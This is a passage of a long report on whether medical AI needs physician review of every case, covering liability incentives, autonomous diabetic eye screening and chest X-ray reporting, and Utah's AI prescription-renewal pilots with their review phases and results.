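A trial has to finish while its result still applies to the AI in use. MASAI enrolled its first patient in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe its results as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. A trial of prescription renewals could finish sooner than one of mammograms, because dangerous potassium levels can appear within weeks of a wrong prescription, while interval cancers take two years to count.

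## What physician sign-off does for liability and accountability

Even if a trial found autonomous prescription renewals as safe as physician-reviewed ones, many people would still want a physician's signature on each renewal. Besides recording a check for errors, the signature identifies someone who will answer for harm and whom the patient can question. It should also mean that someone considered what this patient wants and accepted a risk on her behalf. An AI could become accurate enough to make the error check unnecessary without fulfilling all of these other functions.

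### The case for an accountable physician

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend the physician's role on these grounds in an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarizes the commentary. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, as Rodman's research has found.

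They argue that a treatment plan, unlike a diagnosis, often has no single correct answer, because it involves choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may differ from the patient in health, circumstances or goals, so departing from a guideline is often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation". They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty".

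For an 84-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat who often falls, a blood thinner would lower the risk of a stroke but raise the risk of a dangerous bleed. An AI may estimate both risks better than his physician can, but the estimates don't determine which risk he should accept. He may fear a disabling stroke more than death, or he may care most about staying out of hospital this year.

This is a good argument that accuracy is not enough, but a weaker one that a physician must make the decision, since the choice belongs to the patient, and software could also explain the options and record what he prefers. Parsons and Rodman reply that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That effect on the clinician's behaviour could be good or bad for the patient. For example, a physician who fears a lawsuit may order a scan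 that protects her more than it helps the patient.

They also write that the clinician's ownership is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. Much existing sign-off fails this condition. A physician who confirms forty renewals in a batch has a stake in all of them but has reasoned about few. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026), a site for physicians' commentary, similarly objects that clicking "sign" is not authorship. The argument therefore supports having physicians make fewer decisions, more thoroughly, but gives little support to having them approve everything.

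The American Medical Association takes a similar position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it published in August with the Digital Medicine Society. The framework lists five enduring responsibilities: human connection, clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, stewardship of technology, and training future physicians. Accountability comes under clinical judgment, which also includes balancing competing risks and fitting decisions to the patient's circumstances and goals.

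The framework gives physicians a part in deciding where human oversight remains essential, but it does not call for routine review. Its stated objective is not "to preserve every task physicians perform today". The AMA's John Whyte told Axios more bluntly that "physicians have to be in the loop".

The document contains no test for deciding where oversight is essential and no evidence about safety. According to an agenda from the Digital Medicine Society (2026), the goal of a working session in May was to articulate physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities", so the participants began by assuming that such responsibilities exist. That assumption may well be correct, but a professional association has an obvious interest in finding such responsibilities.

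### Price's objection

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the rules give clinicians a job they are poorly prepared to do. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) describes layers of governance in which national bodies such as the FDA examine some products, hospitals test some of them locally, and the clinician in the room has to deal with whatever remains.

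The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings. A physician who checks one X-ray at a time might correct some of the algorithm's mistakes, but she would be unlikely to discover their cause, because that requires comparing results across hospitals.

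Discrimination by an algorithm is just as hard for physicians to detect while treating individual patients. A federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA. But an algorithm that underestimates illness in one group by a few percent will look normal in almost every individual case.

Price also points out that an expert reviewer is often unavailable. In an interview with Michigan Law, he imagines a tool that can do some of an ophthalmologist's work. If an ophthalmologist has to confirm every result, the tool is useless in places with no ophthalmologist, which need it most.

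He would first narrow the clinician's job. Explaining a result kindly and checking that it is accurate are different tasks, and a hospital should decide which one it expects, then train and support her to do it. In the longer run, he wants the FDA and medical organizations to test AI systems with minimal help from clinicians, as tools for places with little medical expertise. Experts would then audit random samples of the results.

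The experiments on how often physicians catch errors support Price's diagnosis, but his remedy depends on better checks before and after a product reaches the clinic. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, calls existing oversight of safety problems "deeply inadequate" and writes that AI errors often go unnoticed. Unless those checks improve, removing the physician takes away a weak safeguard without replacing it.

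Price disagrees with Parsons and Rodman less than it first appears, because he writes mostly about whether physicians can verify an AI's output, and they write about the choices that remain after the facts are known. Even if a system were shown to be accurate without any physician's help, the man who keeps falling would still need someone to discuss the blood thinner with.

### Blame without control

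A reviewer who cannot catch errors can still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame although a control panel light had led them to think that an open valve was closed.

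The physician who renews the lisinopril prescription can be in a similar position. She could have opened the cardiologist's scanned letter, so she appears to have been in control. But the developer decided what the summary would include, and the clinic decided that she would confirm forty renewals between appointments.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins article that found people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. According to the article, this is because the human operator seems to control how the technology is used. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, quoted in Medical Economics, compares physicians to pilots who must design their own aircraft while flying it. The finding is about people's perceptions, and courts may divide responsibility differently.

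### The legal incentives in a missed drug interaction

Suppose the renewal goes out without a blood test, and the woman on lisinopril and spironolactone has a cardiac arrest from high potassium. In an American malpractice case, she or her family would have to show that the physician's care fell below the standard of a reasonable physician and that this caused the harm.

Saying that the AI recommended the renewal is unlikely to help the physician much. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that AI was not yet part of the standard of care. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization* summarizes a *JAMA* analysis in which Price and colleagues find that physicians take a risk when they reject an AI's recommendation of standard care or follow its recommendation of nonstandard care. Applied to the renewal, where standard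 care is to test first, their reasoning gives four possibilities.

| The AI's output | The physician's decision | Her legal risk if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew without a test | Approves it | High, because a reasonable physician would have looked for new drugs |
| Renew without a test | Overrides it and orders a test | Low |
| Test first | Approves it | Low |
| Test first | Overrides it and renews | Highest, because the AI's warning is on record |

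A physician protects herself from liability by providing standard care, regardless of what the AI recommends or how accurate it is. If the AI correctly recommends something unusual, she takes a legal risk by following the recommendation and almost none by rejecting it. The law may therefore make physicians more likely to override correct recommendations in the cases where AI is better than ordinary practice.

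Some experimental evidence supports the last row. Bettelheim describes research in *NEJM AI* that used simulated trials of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9 percent of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung cancer case, more often than when the AI had also missed it. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rate.

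The radiologist was wrong in both cases, as is usually true of lawsuits that reach a jury. Jurors do not see the many patients for whom a physician rightly ignored a false alarm. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, worries that physicians will order unnecessary scans and examinations to protect themselves. He and his colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce physicians' legal risk, which gives them a reason to review carefully if they have time.

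The threat of a lawsuit may be too remote to change how a physician handles a routine task. Suppose an AI misses a dangerous drug interaction in 1 of 1,000 prescription renewals, a tenth of those patients suffer serious harm, and one in twenty of the harmed patients sues. That is one lawsuit per 200,000 renewals. A physician who approves 40 renewals unread on each of 220 working days a year would face a lawsuit about once in 23 years. Spending two minutes checking each renewal to avoid that lawsuit would take her 293 hours a year.

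Liability encourages too little care when most injured patients never sue, so an organization might not pay for careful review. Under the same invented figures, if a lawsuit costs $500,000 on average, the expected cost is $2.50 per renewal. Two minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour costs $5, so even perfect review would lose money. If every seriously harmed patient received $500,000, the expected cost would be $50 per renewal, and the same review would pay for itself by catching a tenth of the errors, provided it added none.

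Physicians have reasons besides liability to be careful. Mansi and Riedl (2025), who interviewed physicians about AI and the law, write in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* that physicians feel ethically, professionally, and legally responsible for patients.

### What the hospital and the developer stand to lose

A hospital that employs the physician is usually liable for her negligence too, so her signature doesn't remove the hospital's financial risk. But it can draw attention to why she failed to open the letter, and away from why the hospital bought software that skips scanned pages. This gives the hospital a reason to require her signature, but a weaker reason to pay for the time she needs to do a meaningful review.

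Newer guidance could shift some responsibility back to hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have published advice on using AI responsibly. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a *JAMA* Viewpoint, suggests that a physician could cite this advice in court to argue that her organization is responsible. Hospitals that can't afford to follow it would then be in a difficult position. Price (2017), in *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine*, proposes a duty that more hospitals could meet. They would have to check the developer's expertise and whether outsiders had validated the algorithm, but would not have to judge its accuracy themselves.

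The developer benefits most directly from having a physician involved. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Vendors can also use indemnification clauses, which require the customer to cover the vendor's legal losses. The AMA's liability framework targets these clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

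In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and it wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for errors when they require physicians to use a particular product. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the lisinopril case, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to verify what data the AI used.

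The AMA thus wants physicians to remain accountable for decisions while others pay for more of the harm. These positions are consistent if physicians are accountable for their own judgment and the product's maker is liable for hidden defects. But a broad shield would weaken one reason to review carefully, so the meaning of "as intended" matters a lot. If it includes opening the scanned letter, the physician in the example would still be liable.

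### Whether sign-off makes developers careful

A required signature will probably make developers less careful. If the physician and the hospital pay for most of the harm, the developer gains less from preventing it, even though the developer can often prevent it at the lowest cost. If a developer's software handles five million renewals a year, a single update that lets it read scanned letters would cover all of them. Under the earlier assumptions, those renewals would seriously harm 500 patients and lead to 25 lawsuits, a predictable cost that would justify some engineering if the developer had to pay it. Each physician would see such a case too rarely to learn from it.

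There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Hospitals that may have to pay for errors can demand evidence before they buy, and physicians who find faults can report them. The FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a physician can review encourages developers to make errors easier for physicians to find, but it also spares them an examination that might have found the errors first. *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes the guidance on that exemption as an influential model of how people and AI should interact.

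The evidence is inconclusive. Price and Cohen (2023) argue in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* that existing injury law does little to encourage safe medical AI, because the systems are complex and opaque and perform differently from place to place. Their paper is a legal analysis and does not measure the law's effect on safety. The Alabama ruling shows that a licence can protect a developer, but one case cannot show that the developer tested its product less.

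Price's 2026 article on monitoring cites a study of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Fewer than a third had results broken down by sex, and fewer than a quarter had results broken down by age. This suggests that buyers have not been very demanding. Researchers would have to compare similar products sold with and without required physician sign-off to learn whether the sign-off is to blame.

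The law may also be changing. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If so, a licence that leaves the final decision to doctors may protect developers less in future.

### What patients want

Patients' views are a reason to keep some human contact, but they give little guidance on whether to require sign-off. According to epocrates' summary, the American College of Physicians' ethics paper on AI cites survey data in which nearly 60 percent of Americans worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. A patient could have that worry and still be happy for software to renew her prescription. She could also dislike a rule that keeps her physician busy approving other patients' renewals.

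Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the UK about medical AI in interviews and long questionnaires in late 2024. The participants were cautiously optimistic, but all had concerns, including losing control over decisions, poorer care and discrimination. They thought several parties were responsible for addressing such harms, but mainly regulators. That fits Price's approach better than the idea that patients rely on their own doctor to vouch for the AI.

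Townsend and colleagues chose their twenty participants for the range of their views, and so small a group cannot represent the public. Seventeen belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. The responsibility they discussed was also broader than liability for a wrong prescription. A more useful survey would give patients the measured error rate of each option and ask them to choose, for example, between an automatic renewal today with a doctor available by phone and a doctor-approved renewal in three days.

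### Which functions need a review of every case

An insured company can compensate injured patients whether or not a physician reviewed the AI's output, and probably more reliably than a lawsuit over who was at fault would. Insurance also gives the company a reason to reduce errors if its premiums depend on its safety record. But premiums based on lawsuits would reflect only a small part of the harm, so insurance can't replace testing and monitoring.

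A named person should be responsible for explaining what went wrong and preventing it from happening again. The AMA recommends that health systems establish executive accountability for AI. Without the authority to suspend the system and access to its error data, the executive would become another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. With that authority, she can do more about a fault that affects thousands of renewals than any physician who signs them one at a time. However, a company or executive cannot lose a medical licence, so regulators would need some other penalty for recklessness, perhaps the loss of a licence for the AI itself.

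Patients also need someone to question, but only when they have a question. The American College of Physicians wants autonomous AI to be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always set up so that a clinician can be brought in. A clinic could meet the last condition by having a physician who can see the record and change the decision. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* mentions American state bills that would require human review when an insurer denies coverage, the kind of decision people are most likely to contest.

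Weighing a patient's wishes is the function that most needs a physician's attention to the individual case. It still doesn't require a physician to review every output, because many outputs only continue a treatment that the patient and her physician have already chosen. If the woman's potassium is normal and nothing else has changed, renewing her lisinopril involves no new choice. If her potassium is slightly high, someone has to decide whether to reduce the lisinopril, reduce the spironolactone, or accept the risk and test again in a week. A physician should discuss that decision with her, because it depends on why the cardiologist prescribed the spironolactone and how she feels about more blood tests. A system that acts alone on the first kind of case therefore has to recognize the second kind, and the software that missed the cardiologist's letter would not have done so.

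## Where AI already acts without review of every case

A few medical AI systems already decide cases without physician review, or have permission to start. The best studied is an eye test for people with diabetes, which has been on the American market since 2018.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients miss them. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets primary care clinics test for retinopathy. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software interprets the photographs without a physician. It reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she doesn't and should repeat the test in 12 months.

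In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate reading centre determined who had the disease from wider, stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans that the software was not given. This is a better standard than having a doctor read the same images as the software, because it can reveal errors that both would make.

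In the 819 patients whose results the researchers could compare, the software detected 173 of 198 cases of disease (87.4 percent) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients (89.5 percent). Both rates exceeded the researchers' preset targets of 85 and 82.5 percent. The company that makes the system, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, but the preset targets and an outside reading centre left little room for that to affect the result.

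The software also cleared 25 patients who had the disease, about 1 in 23 of those it cleared. Such patients would normally wait a year for their next test. That risk is tolerable in most cases because retinopathy usually worsens slowly, and the FDA's 2018 authorization excludes many of the patients for whom waiting would be too risky. The system is for adults aged 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics may not use it on pregnant women, whose retinopathy can progress quickly, or on people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. It doesn't look for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a clear result can't replace a full examination.

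Abràmoff has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be responsible for its errors, and his company carries malpractice insurance to cover them. The clinic still has to choose suitable patients and follow up on referrals.

Later studies show that more patients get tested when clinics use the AI. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-through for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21, all below the FDA's minimum age for the test, to an AI test at their diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) found that between 2019 and 2021, testing rates rose 7.6 percentage points more at Johns Hopkins clinics that adopted the system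 than at those that didn't. That comparison was not randomised and spans the start of the pandemic.

Neither study measured whether patients kept their sight, and a test prevents blindness only if the patient then gets treatment. In the randomised trial, 16 of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result (64 percent) saw an eye specialist. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with retinopathy that a specialist should see, and 50 of them would see one without AI. If the clinic tests all 100 with the software, it detects about 87, but at a follow-up rate of 64 percent only 56 see a specialist. Raising the software's detection rate to 95 percent would increase that number to 61, while raising follow-up to 90 percent would increase it to 78. A clinic with these figures should therefore spend money on phoning patients before it buys a more accurate model.

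### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a final report only when it finds no abnormality, and passes every other image to a radiologist. A hospital first runs the software on old images, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it report alone. In the MASAI mammography trial, by contrast, a radiologist read every woman's images.

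Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran AI software on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with the readings of specialist chest radiologists. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had identified about 72 percent of the abnormal images.

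That comparison makes the software look better than it is. The software missed so little because it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, and a radiologist who called every doubtful image abnormal would also miss little. Clearing those 120 would have spared radiologists about 8 percent of the total. The software also cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, or 1 in 13 of the images it cleared, though the abnormality was often minor. One critical miss among 130 cleared images is too few to estimate a rate. A hospital needs to know how often its own radiologists would miss a critical finding in the images the software clears, and whether patients come to harm as a result, which this study of stored images could not show.

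No radiologist signs these reports, so a patient injured by a wrong one would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the manufacturer.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Prescription renewals have no equivalent of the reading centre, and two competent physicians can disagree about whether to renew. Utah nevertheless chose renewals for its first clinical experiment with autonomous AI, partly because so many patients wait for them. Doctronic, the company that runs the pilot, says all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas.

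State and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The terms of the waiver are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic's service opened to patients in January 2026.

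A patient verifies her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a newer version of the prescription. She then answers questions about why she takes the drug, whether it works, and any side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. The software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case looks complicated. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

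Doctronic chose the 191 drugs on the original list for their low potential for abuse and established safety records, but they are not harmless. The list includes lisinopril and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative found in headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. An outside reviewer could reasonably have objected to flecainide from the start.

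The evidence before launch was much thinner than for the eye test. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 telehealth urgent care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. Those visits were not renewals, and matching a clinician is a weaker test than matching a better examination. Utah chose to collect the missing evidence during the pilot, with physicians checking every case at first.

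### The phases of review

News reports differ on how quickly that checking would shrink. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples 10 percent of cases. The signed agreement is stricter. In phase one, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone to the pharmacy. Sampling begins only in phase three, at 5 to 10 percent of renewals a month.

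The state has since made the first step harder. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with state approval. This is an improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, Doctronic would need about 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, up from 250, before every group could leave phase one.

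The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. A physician therefore approved each renewal before it went out. This is routine review, so it is premature to describe the pilot as AI that already prescribes alone. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the state decides whether to extend it.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every renewal carries the name and licence of a physician who works for the company. The state says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who relies on the AI, if she is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue her, but the state would not discipline her for allowing a renewal to be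 issued in her name without reading it.

The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, and may not use its terms of service to broadly disclaim liability. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the original contract unclear on this point. She also warned that a vendor could change its tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's licensing board, lists clearer liability terms among later changes to the pilot and names Mello as a member of the state's advisory group.

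### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 percent. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Physicians judged 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious.

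For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first physician accepted 655 and questioned 65, and the second agreed with the AI in about 43 of the 65. In the remaining 22 cases, neither physician was willing to renew on the information the AI had gathered. Of the 280 requests that the AI escalated, physicians thought about 87 could have been renewed without escalation.

The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because it counts any renewal where at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI. If each physician questioned 9 percent of renewals at random, at least one would agree with the AI 99 percent of the time, whether or not it was right. The second physician also saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, and would probably have questioned some of the accepted ones if she had reviewed them too.

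Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. Even if they were honest, they may have leaned towards their employer's product, and they saw each recommendation before judging it, which tends to produce agreement. The state has begun an independent evaluation of the data. According to its slides, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, though the state concluded that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence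 of benefit yet. Physicians had approved every renewal, so the lack of incidents can't show what would have happened without them.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many of its escalations physicians found too cautious. That would save patients time, but the physicians who judged those escalations unnecessary had not tracked what happened to the patients afterward. The state says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

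### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgment to adjust doses and check for side effects and new interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

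The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, patients must still see a physician regularly, and a physician was reviewing every renewal. They said the pilot therefore already met the standard of care, and they invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

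This answers the board's worry about April 2026 but not its worry about phase three, when most renewals would go out unreviewed. The board's case is also incomplete, because it describes how physicians should handle refills. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, while the AI at least asks each patient about side effects and other medicines. It would be fairer to compare the AI with how busy clinics actually handle refills, but nobody in the dispute has measured how often those refills go wrong.

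A more specific disagreement is over access to records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, and weighs the advantages against the fact that clinicians often renew prescriptions with little information. The state's later slides list improved record requirements among the changes. For the woman on lisinopril, the interview might work better than the clinic's software did, since the AI would ask what else she takes and she might mention the spironolactone. If she forgot, the AI would recommend renewal, and a physician who read only the transcript would probably agree.

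Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to autonomous refills in principle. Robert Steinbrook, who directs its health research, called the pilot a dangerous first step towards autonomous medical practice, and said that AI should neither refill prescriptions by itself nor present itself as a doctor. He wants federal regulators to step in. This would have a practical advantage, since the FDA can demand a trial before a product reaches patients, as it did for the eye test. But even excellent trial results would not resolve an objection in principle, and that objection doesn't account for patients who run out of tablets while they wait for a physician.

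### The new pilots of October 2026

Utah has expanded its experiment to include first prescriptions for acne, more prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

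The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI diagnoses the patient and starts a treatment. To compensate, the state lets the AI prescribe only creams and gels, and requires it to turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. Each stage also requires more review than in Doctronic's pilot.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne |
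|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | One physician reviews every renewal | Two independent physicians review every prescription |
| After it goes out | Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |
| Long term | Physicians review 5–10% a month | Physicians review at least 10% a month, and every reported adverse event or disagreement |

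To leave the first stage, Nolla's AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a mandatory stopping rule, across hundreds of cases. Doctronic's AI would fail the agreement requirement at 91 percent and pass it at 97, so the result would depend on how agreement is defined. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The timing is also better, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's twelve months when the service opens to customers, while Doctronic's began when the parties signed, more than two months before launch.

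The state also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Auditing firms and academic health organizations are to examine de-identified decision logs and try to make the safeguards fail. This addresses the most obvious weakness of the Doctronic data, which is that the company evaluated its own system. However, evaluators still can't tell from the logs whether a patient was taking a drug they never mentioned.

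### What agreement with a physician can prove

The eye test, the X-ray software and the Utah pilots all limit the AI to a narrow task, exclude the patients most likely to come to harm, and send doubtful cases to a physician. An unnecessary referral usually means an extra appointment, while a missed disease can do much more harm, so it makes sense to set the software to refer too often. Physicians therefore keep much of the work. They would still read about 92 percent of the Danish X-rays and handle 28 percent of the Utah renewals. These examples support letting AI act alone on selected cases, but they don't show that a whole clinic could do without physicians.

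They differ in how anyone would find out that the AI was wrong. The eye test had to match better images of the retina. Doctronic's AI has had to match a physician who reads what it has written. Suppose the AI and a physician each decide whether a renewal is appropriate, they disagree in a share *d* of cases, and the physician is wrong in a share *p*. The AI's own error rate can then be anywhere in this range:

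|*d* − *p*| ≤ AI error rate ≤ *d* + *p*

A 9 percent disagreement rate, as in Utah, is compatible with a range of AI error rates. If physicians erred in 5 percent of cases, the AI could be wrong in as few as 4 percent, if the two never erred on the same patient. It could be wrong in as many as 14 percent if it made every mistake the physician made and was also wrong in every disagreement.

Agreement between physicians and the AI is still worth measuring. A low rate would have been a good reason to stop the pilot, and a physician who reads the transcript can notice that the interview skipped the patient's allergies. If independent physicians who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other, that would be fair evidence that its decisions fall within the normal range of practice. A patient might reasonably accept that, since her own doctor's decisions fall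 within the same range.

But the normal range includes mistakes that most physicians make, and severe errors are too rare to affect an agreement rate. Even if physicians found no severe errors in the 1,250 patients of the original first two phases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.24 percent. Sampling would be slow to reveal such errors. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a severe error in 1 of every 1,000, a 5 percent sample would have only a 39 percent chance of including one in any month, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it.

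Patient outcomes would be a better guide, but most of the measures in Doctronic's agreement concern approval, agreement, escalation, speed and customer satisfaction. The company must report any harm "of which [it] becomes aware", but it may not learn of every harm. For example, if a patient's potassium rises and her heart stops, an ambulance will take her to a hospital that may not know an AI renewed her prescription.

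## What could replace routine physician review

A physician who approves every renewal can stop a wrong one before it reaches the patient. A clinic that gives up this review needs other ways to prevent serious errors, notice the ones that happen, and stop the system when they become too common. No single method does all of this, so the clinic would have to combine several.

### A narrow scope and a safety case

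The simplest safeguard is to limit what the system may do. A clinic could let it renew lisinopril only at the current dose, and only for patients who have had a normal potassium result in the past year and no new prescription from elsewhere. Liu proposes recording these permissions and conditions in an "automation scope of practice", together with an "autonomy safety case" that links the system's authority to evidence from the site where it will be used.

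Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The National Health Service in England already requires one from the makers of health software and from the organizations that deploy it. Part of a safety case for prescription renewals might look like this:

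| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows every drug the patient takes | Pharmacists compare its drug lists with the pill bottles of 500 patients | Scanned letters that it cannot read |
| It refers every patient with abnormal potassium to a physician | Tests on altered records, and a search for abnormal results it let through | A laboratory whose results arrive late |
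| The clinic can stop it within minutes | A drill every three months | Nobody on duty at night has the authority |

Writing the first row would probably have exposed the fault in the lisinopril example, because someone would have had to ask where the drug list comes from.

A safety case can fail if the people who write it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, largely because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe. Two years without a known accident can lead people to assume the same about a renewal system, so a hospital should pay outsiders to look for flaws in its safety case. Liu proposes a version of the safety case and illustrates it with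 documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, but does not show that a safety case makes delegated action safe.

### A silent trial before launch

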